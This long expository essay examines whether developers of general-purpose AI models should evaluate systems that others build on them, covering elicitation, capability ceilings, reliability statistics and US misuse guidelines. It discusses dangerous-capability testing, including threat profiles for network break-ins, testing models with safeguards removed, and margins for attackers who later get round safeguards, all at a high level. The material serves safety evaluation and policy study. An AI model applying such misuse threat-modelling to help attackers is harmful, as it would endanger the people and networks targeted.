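# Holding AI model developers to evaluations of systems they did not build

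## Models, systems and what a capability evaluation measures

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network that a company trains on very large amounts of text, images or other data, and that can be used for many different tasks. Few people use such a model directly. Most use it through a product, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, a talking toy or a program that writes up a doctor's notes, which is often made by a different company that rents or downloads the model. The company that trained the model tests it with capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. People disagree about whether it is fair and useful to require that company to test the capabilities of other companies' products too. Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between a model and a system, and on what exactly a test score measures.

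### From a model to a hospital's note-taking tool

A hospital might want software to write up its consultations. The first company in the chain that supplies it is the developer, which trains a general-purpose language model. The trained model consists of a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, which specifies how a computer combines those numbers with an input. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model does nothing else, and it runs only when other software calls it.

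A second company, the system builder, supplies that other software. Its program records the consultation, turns the speech into text, and places the transcript below standing instructions to use the hospital's format, list every drug and dose, and add nothing that nobody said. The instructions and transcript form the prompt. The program then uses a sampling method to pick one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the note is complete. The builder may also connect the program to the patient's earlier records, add a filter that flags any note without an allergy section, and design the screen on which the doctor corrects and signs the draft. If the tool is later to draft a referral and book the appointment by itself, the builder will need a scaffold, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through many steps.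 The system consists of the model and all of these other parts.

The hospital is the deployer because it uses the finished system in its own work. Its clinics supply the deployment context, meaning the users, the task, the tools and data, the oversight and the stakes. That context includes a tired doctor who signs drafts without reading them.

The same distinction applies to well-known products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Lawmakers have found the distinction harder to draw. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found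 definitions of "AI model" sparse and often derivative, even though new laws give model suppliers and system suppliers different duties. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. These definitions settle the hospital's case as described. The case is harder if the system builder fine-tunes the model, training it further on medical notes, because its parameters then differ somewhat from those the developer tested.

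A company can also have several roles at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. One organisation can be upstream of some firms and downstream of others.

Proposals name the roles inconsistently, which matters to anyone comparing them. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, list six: the producer, who designs and supplies models or components; the provider, who offers a product or service; the partner, who does work such as integration or auditing; the deployer, who makes a system or its outputs available to staff or customers; the user; and the affected entity, who in the hospital's case is the patient. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) instead uses "deployer" for whoever adapts the model to a use, which makes the software company the deployer and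 the hospital a "user". European law, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out, has model providers, system providers and deployers, so "provider" alone could mean either company.

Knowledge is spread unevenly along the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that users understand best how they will use the tool and how a failure would affect them, but they may not know about limitations that arose earlier in the chain. The developer knows its model but has never seen the clinic where the tool is used.

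### Why nobody can test a model bare

Suppose the developer wants to know how good its model is at medical arithmetic. The weights produce no answer until someone writes a prompt and chooses a sampling method.

In practice, an evaluator fixes many details of the system and how it is tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists, among other things to specify, the exact version of the system, the template that turns each test item into a prompt, and the "operational context", meaning the means of access, the settings, the tools and the budget of tokens or queries. One of these settings is temperature, which controls how often a less likely token is chosen over the most likely one. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European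 Union, also lists how much step-by-step reasoning the model may do before it answers, how many attempts it gets, and whether its safeguards are on. The company that hosts the model can also affect the results, because different hosts may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

So an evaluator who sits down to test "the model" has, before the first question, already built a small system. Usually the evaluator builds several, trying out prompts and settings to draw out the model's best performance. Elicitation is the name for this effort, and it can extend to tools, more computing time or fine-tuning. The score that ends up beside the model's name is then roughly the best that any of these attempts achieved:

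φ_reported(m) ≈ max over s in S(m) of φ(s)

Here m is the model, and s is one system built on it, with its own prompt, sampling method, tools and so on. S(m) is the set of systems the evaluators tried. φ(s) is the score of system s on the test they chose, and φ_reported(m) is the score they publish under the model's name. "Max" means the largest of the scores.

The important part is S(m), the set of systems that evaluators tried. It may contain three systems or three hundred, out of an unlimited number that people could build. Evaluators also exclude some systems on purpose, as when a test of mental arithmetic bans calculators.

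An example with invented numbers shows what follows. The test consists of 200 dosage calculations, and all four systems run on the same model.

| System (all figures invented) | Correct out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 122 | 61% |
| Reasons in steps, then answers | 156 | 78% |
| Reasons in steps and has a calculator | 186 | 93% |
| The hospital's note-taking tool | 140 | 70% |

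The developer tried the systems in the top three rows, which scored 61%, 78% and 93%, so it reports the highest score, 93%. If nobody had thought of the calculator, it would have reported 78% for the same weights. The hospital's tool, which was not in S(m), scores 70%. Its builder gave it no calculator and cut the reasoning short because doctors will not wait, which is an ordinary engineering decision. A third company could connect the model to a drug reference database and score 96%. The reported 93% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the systems other people build with the model.

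Real differences can be as large as the invented ones. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports a gap of 28 percentage points between one model's scores with the best and worst scaffolds on a test of general assistant tasks.

The "≈" is there because each φ(s) is estimated from a limited number of questions and depends partly on chance, so the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Ten equally good prompts, for example, will get different scores on 200 questions, and the best of the ten will look better than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to split the test items into separate sets where they can: a handful for first experiments, typically 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, which nobody looks at until the adjusting is over.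 It lists failing to separate tuning from final scoring among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation.

A capability is therefore less definite than a league table suggests. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark result is an inference that presupposes some theory of what it means to be capable at a task. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer such a theory, which is roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". Models do not try in any ordinary sense, so they spend most of their effort making that word precise. The conditional form still fits evaluation practice, because what a model can do is a matter of what would happen under suitable conditions, which somebody has to supply.

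### The capability ceiling and fitness for a use

People test AI for different reasons, and the terms they use should distinguish those reasons. Xia and Zhu define capability evaluation as an assessment of everything a general-purpose model or system can do, including unplanned and potentially dangerous capabilities. They define system evaluation as the assessment of a whole system against particular criteria or general benchmarks, and they include several activities under it. Verification checks whether the system meets its written requirements, for example that every drug mentioned in a consultation appears in the note. Validation checks whether the system meets its users' needs, since a note can meet every requirement and still be useless to the next doctor. Risk assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, while impact assessment covers wider and longer-term effects, such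 as what happens to doctors who no longer write their own notes. Xia and Zhu look beyond the model because testing the object-recognition model in a self-driving car does not show that the car is safe, since its safety also depends on how it steers.

The most important distinction is between a model's capability ceiling and a system's fitness for a use. The capability ceiling is the best performance that any system built on the model could reach. Fitness for a use is whether a particular system works reliably enough in a particular deployment context.

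A claim about how dangerous a model is concerns its ceiling, the best performance of any system that could be built with it. If a developer says that its model could not help a novice to make a biological weapon, the claim covers every such system, including ones with better tools and prompts than the developer thought of, and a single counterexample refutes it. Evaluators try only some of the possible systems, so the reported score (luck aside) can be below the ceiling but not above it. A high score on a dangerous task therefore shows that the model is capable of it, because somebody has built a system that does it. A low score shows only that the evaluators did not find such a system, and how reassuring that is depends on how hard they looked. Developers have faced this difficulty. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several of them released models with additional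 safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices to develop such weapons.

The hospital, by contrast, wants to know whether this tool, used by its own doctors with its own patients, will leave out a penicillin allergy. A high ceiling does not answer that question, because it shows only that some system does well, not that this one does. A low ceiling would be more useful, because if serious attempts with many systems all produced poor notes, the hospital could avoid wasting money on the tool.

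A system can be very likely to succeed at least once in several attempts and still be unlikely to succeed every time. If it succeeds at a task seven times in ten (again an invented figure) and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. Evaluators call this measure pass@5. The chance that all five succeed, called pass^5, is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. Pass@5 is the relevant measure for a criminal who can check the results and try again, while pass^5 is the relevant one for the hospital, which has a new patient each time and needs every attempt to succeed.

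In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that reliability is independent of raw capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable while a less capable one is very dependable within its limits. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, through two sets of agent tasks, repeating each task five times. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period but reliability only a little, and agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. These results also describe systems rather than models alone, since the team used a single scaffold for each set of tasks and acknowledges that other scaffolds could give quite different reliability profiles.

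A proper test for the hospital would resemble the system's actual work more than an exam. Singapore's AI Safety Institute warns in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that strong leaderboard results do not guarantee fitness for deployment. One of its examples is a medical documentation system, which should be tested on summaries of clinician–patient conversations rather than on multiple-choice questions. The evaluator should access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory. For the pass mark, the institute suggests naming failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and otherwise comparing the system with an earlier version, with similar systems or with people doing the same job. An invented dose would presumably be one of the unacceptable failures. Such a test requires the builder's software and something close to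 the hospital's data, and the developer has neither unless someone provides them.

### What it means to hold a developer to a test

The phrase "held to" covers several arrangements, and arguments about it go astray when people slide from one to another.

Regulation makes testing a legal duty, and an authority can punish a company that neglects it. Under a voluntary code, a company promises to test, by signing a common text or publishing its own. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, asks for evaluations with external validity, meaning that results should carry over from the test to real-world conditions. Some guidance involves no promise, such as *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2026. It is addressed to deployers, developers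 and outside evaluators, and does not settle which of them should do the testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as largely voluntary, with a small number of regulatory regimes beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements.

A contract is narrower, because normally only the parties can enforce it, and the patient is not one of them. The software company might pay the developer to run its model on a thousand sample consultations, or insist on a warranty. Finally, legal liability arises after the harm, when a court must decide who was at fault, even if nobody demanded a test beforehand. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of their system had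 drawn out the behaviour.

No law could sensibly require a developer to test every product built on its model, but a contract to test one hospital's tool for a fee is ordinary business.

The question is whether it is fair and useful to hold the developer of a general-purpose model to tests of how capable other companies' systems are. One answer is that the developer should do the testing, because it knows the model best and can build stand-ins for the systems that others are likely to make. A second is that the system builder should do it, because it knows the system's prompts, tools and users. A third is that they should divide the work. The developer would look for the capability ceiling and pass on what it finds, and the system builder would test whether its own product is fit for its use.

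## The case for holding the developer to system-level evaluation

A system-level evaluation tests either a complete system or a model inside a scaffold that resembles one. The strongest argument for making developers run such evaluations concerns severe misuse, such as an attack on a hospital's computer network, rather than the quality of the hospital's notes. The argument has five premises.

1. A model is as dangerous as the systems that people can build on it. On its own, a model can write a paragraph about breaking into a network. With a command line, a memory and several hundred steps to work through, the same model may be able to break in. A test without those parts measures something that no attacker would bother to use. Capability is still only part of the danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, in its draft guidelines *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), points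 out that serious harm often takes a chain of tasks, of which a model may help with only some. Controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything the model can do.

2. Before release, only the developer and the people it lets in can test the model thoroughly. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal reveals nothing about ability. The developer can test a version without that training. It can also read the reasoning traces, which are the working that a model writes out before it answers and of which customers often see only a summary. A trace can show whether an attempt failed because the model lacked some knowledge, misread a tool's output or refused. The developer also has the computing power to repeat a long test hundreds of times, and staff who know how to get the most out of the model. Outsiders can share some of this. NIST (2026), the US standards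 agency, reported that its AI centre had agreements with leading developers that gave it privileged access to models before and after deployment, and that waived terms of service so that its staff could attack the safeguards. It had that access because the developers agreed.

3. Thousands of system builders can rely on one good test. Suppose that a thorough test of whether a model can help with network attacks costs $2 million, and that 5,000 companies build products on the model (both figures are invented). One shared test costs $400 per company. If every company ran its own, the total bill would be $10 billion, and most of the money would go on rediscovering the same facts about the same weights. Sharing has a drawback, though. If the developer misses a capability, all 5,000 companies inherit the mistake.

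4. Small system builders cannot test for severe misuse, and the most worrying ones would not want to. A company of twelve people that makes note-taking software has no specialist in network attacks, let alone in biological weapons. The developer may not have one either. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that information about such weapons may be closely guarded, and that developers may lack access to the necessary experts. But a large developer can hire specialists or ask a government for help, which is more than the twelve people can do. The more important point is that an attacker is a system builder too. A criminal who connects a model to hacking tools will not submit the result for evaluation, so somebody else has to work out in advance what such a system could do.

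5. The developer decides whether to release the model before outside companies have built their products on it. At that point it can test little except stand-ins. The decision may also be hard to reverse, because once anyone can download the weights, nobody can do much to stop people from copying and modifying them. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats evaluation before deployment as a way to decide the conditions of release and the design of safeguards. A test that a customer runs six months later comes too late for either.

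Together these premises support a duty to build stand-in systems and test them before release, but they leave open who should enforce it. Several large developers have voluntarily taken on a version of this duty through published safety frameworks, which each company writes and can change itself. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies name capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, test for them, and use the results in decisions about further development and release.

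### The steps for one capability

To assess whether a model could help someone break into a medium-sized company's computer network, the developer would start before training it, by writing what the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls a threat profile. The profile describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and what harm would follow. A small criminal gang, for example, might find a flaw in software that the target exposes to the internet, write code that exploits it, move from the first machine to others, and copy or lock the data. A foreign intelligence service would need a separate profile, since it has more people and money and probably wants something else. The developer would also look at what people already do with similar models, because the institute counts only the additional risk from the new model.

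Next, the developer would choose its scaffolds. The model needs an environment with ordinary computer utilities, such as a command line and a text editor, and a practice network to attack, because the developer would learn little about the gang's chances from a list of security questions and answers. The developer might try a plain scaffold, a popular open-source one, and a purpose-built one in which one copy of the model plans and several others carry out the parts. These scaffolds should represent what attackers could build, which may look nothing like the products that the developer's customers sell.

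Running every test at full strength would take a lot of work, so developers usually begin with less demanding ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes three approaches that a developer can use in order of increasing effort. A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one. If the new model consistently scores lower than a model the developer has already judged safe enough to release, testing may stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can supply a skill whose absence currently prevents the harm. For example, if experts think amateurs fail because they cannot write working attack code, the developer tests whether the model can write it for them. A threat simulation covers a large part of the attack from end to end. People attempt the attack on a replica network with and without the model, and the evaluators measure how much more often they succeed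 with the model.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a model's failure at one necessary step of an attack can be strong evidence that it would fail at the whole attack. That inference is safe only when the attacker has no other way to complete the step, and a gang with one good programmer, for example, does not need the model to write the code.

At each stage, the institute asks developers to get the highest performance they can from the model by adjusting prompts, changing the scaffold, fine-tuning or other means. The European Union's code of practice has a similar rule. The institute also suggests testing the model without its safeguards, with them, and inside a downstream system. The first test measures the model's ability, and the others help to show whether an attacker could access that ability. If the testers have less time or expertise than real attackers would, the institute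 suggests compensating by making their job easier, for example by giving them more access to the model or dividing a complex task into pieces.

Even good testers miss abilities that other people later find. The institute therefore recommends a margin of safety, to allow for what attackers may learn after release about misusing the model, adding to it and getting round its safeguards. The margin should be larger when the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. The institute does not attach a number to it, but a developer could do so with a rule like this one, under which it releases the model with its ordinary safeguards only if

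φ_best + u + g < T

Here φ_best is the best score any tested system achieved, u is an allowance for statistical uncertainty, and g is an allowance for better prompts, tools and scaffolds that people will invent after release. T is the score at which the developer has decided it needs stronger safeguards.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the best system succeeds in 11 of 50 simulated attacks, or 22%. With only 50 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 35%, so the margin for uncertainty, u, is 13 percentage points. The developer reruns some older models in the newest scaffolds and finds that a year of improvements added 20 points to their scores, so it sets g, the allowance for future improvements, at 20. The total is 22 + 13 + 20, or 55%. If the threshold T is 50%, the model needs stronger safeguards, even though its measured score was less than half of T. The weak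 point of any such rule is g, because it is a guess about what other people will invent, and a company in a hurry to release has a reason to guess low.

The last step is to test again when the tools change. The developer may give the model a web browser, someone may publish a better scaffold, or long runs may become cheap enough for a gang to afford. The weights are the same, but the old score no longer describes what people can do with them. If a new test gives a worrying result, a developer that hosts the model can tighten the safeguards or restrict who may use it. A developer that publishes the weights cannot take them back, so it has good reason to require a larger safety margin before release.

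### The US draft guidelines and their critics

Many of these steps come from NIST AI 800-1, the voluntary draft guidelines of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. The guidelines cover deliberate misuse of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so.

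The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines on misuse risk is still aimed mainly at model developers, according to NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The Institute gives reasons close to the second and fifth premises above. Initial developers know most about a model's design and baseline capabilities, they control how it first becomes available, and steps they take early can reduce risk across many later applications. The Institute asks them to evaluate capabilities during training, after training, and when the model is part of a downstream system or interface. The last request is for system-level evaluation, though not for a test of every customer's product. The Institute also asks developers to record their methods in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the evaluation, publish results where this is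 safe, and tell the companies that build on the model what they should do about misuse.

Other organisations have smaller roles. System builders and deployers should start from the information the developer shares and manage the risks specific to their own deployment, since their design choices and safeguards can change the risk. Cloud companies should help protect the model's weights from theft. Model-hosting platforms and app stores can set terms of service and watch for misuse. Outside evaluators and academics can check the developer's work and improve the methods. Users can report incidents, and government agencies can contribute classified knowledge about threats, which partly addresses the concern that developers lack expertise.

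The draft appears to have stalled. On 2 March 2026 NIST (2026) still listed the second version among its current drafts, almost a year after the comment period closed. When NIST presented its work on AI evaluation to an advisory committee later that month, it listed three newer documents and some forthcoming guidelines but not this draft. The institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader, received $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News). The centre still writes guidance, and sixteen days after that report it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how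 much AI adds to what people can do. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

Some commenters on the first draft of the misuse guidelines asked for more attention to systems. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued that what an AI can do depends partly on its access to external tools. It recommended assessing both absolute capabilities and capabilities conditional on components such as scaffolds and tools. A developer that followed this advice could report one score for the model with a command line and another with a web browser as well. Readers would see how much each tool added, and the developer would know which new tools required a retest. The second draft recommends adjusting the scaffold to get the best performance, but its main recommendations do not include reporting separate scores.

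In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, comments with the same title as the draft, GovAI's Schuett, Williams and colleagues recommended that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case before deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a specific deployment context. This is demanding for a general-purpose model. A developer can write a safety case for its own chatbot because it controls the filters and can watch how people use it. It cannot write one for 5,000 products that its customers have not built yet, unless it sets conditions, such as keeping a certain filter switched on, and somebody checks that customers meet them.

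Schuett and colleagues also wanted guidance on AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little explicit instruction. Their recommendation for agents covered monitoring after deployment, not testing before it. They asked developers to take additional steps to manage the risks from what others build on their models, but would let developers of less capable models use lighter versions of the practices. By their estimate, at least 180 publicly released models met the size criterion in the government's definition, and few if any posed serious risks at the time.

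### A scaffold that is nobody's product

One objection is that the developer tests a scaffold that only imitates a product, so the published score describes a system no customer will ever run. A company whose own product works differently might reasonably ask why it should care about that score.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to find the most a model can do, so a successful break-in counts even if nobody sells the system that achieved it. When a test finds nothing, the strength of the scaffold still matters more than its resemblance to existing products. Attackers can build something better than the average customer's product, so the developer needs to test with scaffolds at least as good as theirs, plus a margin for the ones it failed to anticipate.

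The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked AISI to distinguish predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots. A developer can test a model for the ability to design a dangerous molecule without knowing who its customers will be, but it cannot test in the same way whether a chatbot will give bad advice to a particular company's users.

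The reply therefore fails for reliability, because a test of the hospital's note-taking tool has to resemble that tool closely. Hard elicitation can even make the developer's figure less useful to the hospital, because every clever prompt and extra attempt makes the tested system less like the plain one the doctors use. The developer could run a separate consistency test on an ordinary scaffold, but the results might not carry over to the hospital's scaffold. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own tests. The US draft guidelines also do not recommend that developers run such a test, since they exclude accidental harm, such as harm from a note that omits a penicillin allergy.

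## The case for leaving evaluation to whoever builds the system

People who would leave evaluation to the system builder argue that most of what can go wrong with an AI product depends on where and how somebody uses it, and that the developer sees very little of that. To them, a typical case is a developer that has tested its model thoroughly for network attacks but still doesn't know whether a hospital's note-taking tool leaves out penicillin allergies. They argue that the developer could not test every use or repair most of the faults it found in other companies' products, and that a duty to try would require it to inspect its own customers.

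### Safety depends on context

Engineers already treat most other machines this way. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limit and the weather. Safety work on large language models usually focuses on hazards that aren't specific to any application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

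The best-known argument for leaving evaluation to whoever builds the system comes from Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click on a link. The same text could appear in an ordinary work email. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would ask is ordinary synthetic biology, and a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

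These examples show that a model often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, but a developer may still be able to measure what the model can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim otherwise. They want red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to give early warning of new abilities, such as automating a whole cyberattack, from scanning social media to hiding the traces. Developers already run similar threat simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have outsiders lead the red teaming, because a developer that builds the best attack tool it can may discover a danger it cannot remove. From the developer's point of view, they write, it is "much better for them to not find out in the first place".

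The essay is mainly about misuse, and its argument has exceptions. Some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful however they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor also set aside over-reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they say studying models makes sense. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), disagrees with the essay less than the two titles suggest. He argues that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

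Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved a little further towards testing by developers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they would still rather strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids against attack than restrict what companies may release. But they consider voluntary evaluations before deployment a fairly modest step that could give defenders more time to prepare. They remain doubtful about tests of ordinary products: "Model evaluation doesn't tell us if products are useful", Narayanan wrote in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*.

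### What the developer cannot see

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told NIST in February 2024 that anyone who assesses only the model will usually "lack specific visibility" into how other companies will deploy or fine-tune it, and into how those changes affect the risk. CDT (2024) wrote that a system that scans job applications may carry a high risk of discrimination and a low risk of encouraging self-harm, while a general-purpose model could carry an unknown risk of both.

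Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why general-purpose models are harder to test than software built for one task. If the software predicts who will repay a loan, for example, the evaluator knows what counts as a right answer and what inputs the software will face, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no such task, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, which are often only weakly connected to any particular job. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators generally aim their rules at uses and consequences. Solon Barocas, one of the paper's four authors, works at Microsoft Research. Microsoft both develops models and builds products on other companies' models, so it has commercial interests on both sides of the question.

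Wang and colleagues do allow rules based on a model's technical properties, but only if rules about uses would be impractical, the benefits outweigh the harms, and the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. A required test of whether a model can help with biological weapons might meet these conditions, but a required test of medical note-taking probably would not, because a health regulator can write rules about medical notes.

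The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reached a similar view. Between January and April 2024, the institute, a British research body, interviewed 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed the literature. It concluded that nobody can test a model's safety "in a vacuum", because safety also depends on the users, the interface, the tools and the surroundings. Even small changes to an application could alter its behaviour unpredictably. The institute still thought laboratory tests were valuable when paired with tests in context.

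That was expert opinion about an earlier generation of models, and newer work provides measurements. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their main business and tested six models in four commercial products. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 out of 100 in one product and 53.45 in another. Scores also varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Tasks based on clinical trials revealed a failure that a developer testing only coding would not have found. The agents could respond correctly to a single event but treated each visit as if it were the first, so they missed the point at which repeated problems should lead to a smaller dose or withdrawal from the trial.

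### Counting the contexts

Suppose a law required the developer to test its model in every kind of deployment context. To use invented numbers, 100 domains (from medical notes to tax advice), 10 sets of tools, 5 groups of users and 5 levels of autonomy would give the developer 25,000 combinations to test.

A large developer could afford a quick check of each context. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight standard benchmarks at about $800 in fees. If each context needed a test of about that size, the total would be $20 million. But a quick check cannot show that a serious failure is rare.

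Suppose the hospital's tool omits an allergy with probability p each time one comes up, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no omissions in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees none wants to know how high p could still be, and by convention stops believing in values of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the highest believable failure rate is

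p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 100 trials. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials of that one system with no failures, or about 47,000 with a single failure.

A hospital might well want a bound that low, because a tool that omits one allergy in 10,000 and handles a million a year will omit about 100 of them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about language models in general, that improbable events eventually become certain at large scale.

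In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents through 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. A short medical note would probably cost less, and a long programming task more.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Fees for one system | Fees for 25,000 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 | $14 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 | $140 million |
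| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 | $1.4 billion |

The developer would owe the $1.4 billion in fees again for each new model, and the rest of the work would be harder. Somebody has to check the outputs. If a doctor needs two minutes for each note, checking 30,000 notes takes 1,000 hours, and checking that many in each of the 25,000 contexts would take 25 million hours. The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent of one another, so 30,000 recordings of the same ten actors would not be adequate.

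The calculation overstates the problem in some ways. Many contexts resemble one another, and a developer with records of how customers use its model could start with the common ones. Better tests can also replace some of the volume. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares an ordinary set of prompts with a test that provokes harm from a risky model nine times in ten and from an acceptable one only once in ten. One clean result on the second test provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean results on ordinary prompts, when the harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts. For the hospital, such a test might use consultations in which the patient mentions penicillin while leaving the room. It would find weaknesses with fewer trials, but it would not give the failure rate in an ordinary clinic.

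The calculation is also a weak argument against requiring tests for dangerous capabilities, because the developer can concentrate on the few contexts where an attack is most likely to succeed, without needing 30,000 clean trials in each of the others. It does rule out a duty to show that other companies' products are reliable.

The system builder has one or a few contexts to test, and a source of trials that the developer lacks. If the hospital's clinics produce 1,000 notes a day and doctors correct every draft during a trial period, the builder will have 30,000 checked notes in a month. This works only if the doctors read the drafts, and the builder would need to do a good deal of testing before it used the tool with patients.

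### A duty without power over the product

Suppose the developer did test the hospital's tool and found that it omits one allergy in 200 because the builder told the model to keep every note under 150 words. The developer cannot edit that instruction. It can retrain the model, which changes it for every other customer, or warn the builder, who may ignore the warning. If the law holds the developer responsible for the result, it will want more control, such as a contract that lets it approve prompts, inspect data and cut off customers who refuse.

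The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, objected in its comment on the first draft of NIST's misuse guidelines to making developers "micromanage the downstream uses of models by deployers". It gave the example of summarising a restaurant's lunch menu and summarising threats from a terrorist organisation, which are the same technical task with very different stakes. The developer cannot anticipate every such use. Some of the Alliance's members are companies that would save money under lighter duties, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

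The argument holds up fairly well for ordinary products. A model developer that had to answer for every medical use might forbid medical uses, and hospitals would lose good tools along with bad ones. If it demanded prompts and transcripts instead, the builder would have to give its trade secrets, and possibly patients' records, to a company that may sell a competing product. It is also unclear which developer should inspect a product that runs on more than one company's models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that 9 explicitly let users choose between models from different companies. If a product offered models from three developers, each could be required to test it.

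A developer that hosts its model, however, can restrict access and search past queries for signs of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of search a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model. A duty to act on what the developer can see would therefore have some practical effect.

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up nearly all control over how the model is used. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and alter it. The developer may never learn who these users are, and it cannot test products it doesn't know exist. The AI Alliance objected that NIST's recommendations to monitor use and to be able to withdraw access were inconsistent with the nature of open models, and suggested that others in the supply chain could carry out some of them more easily.

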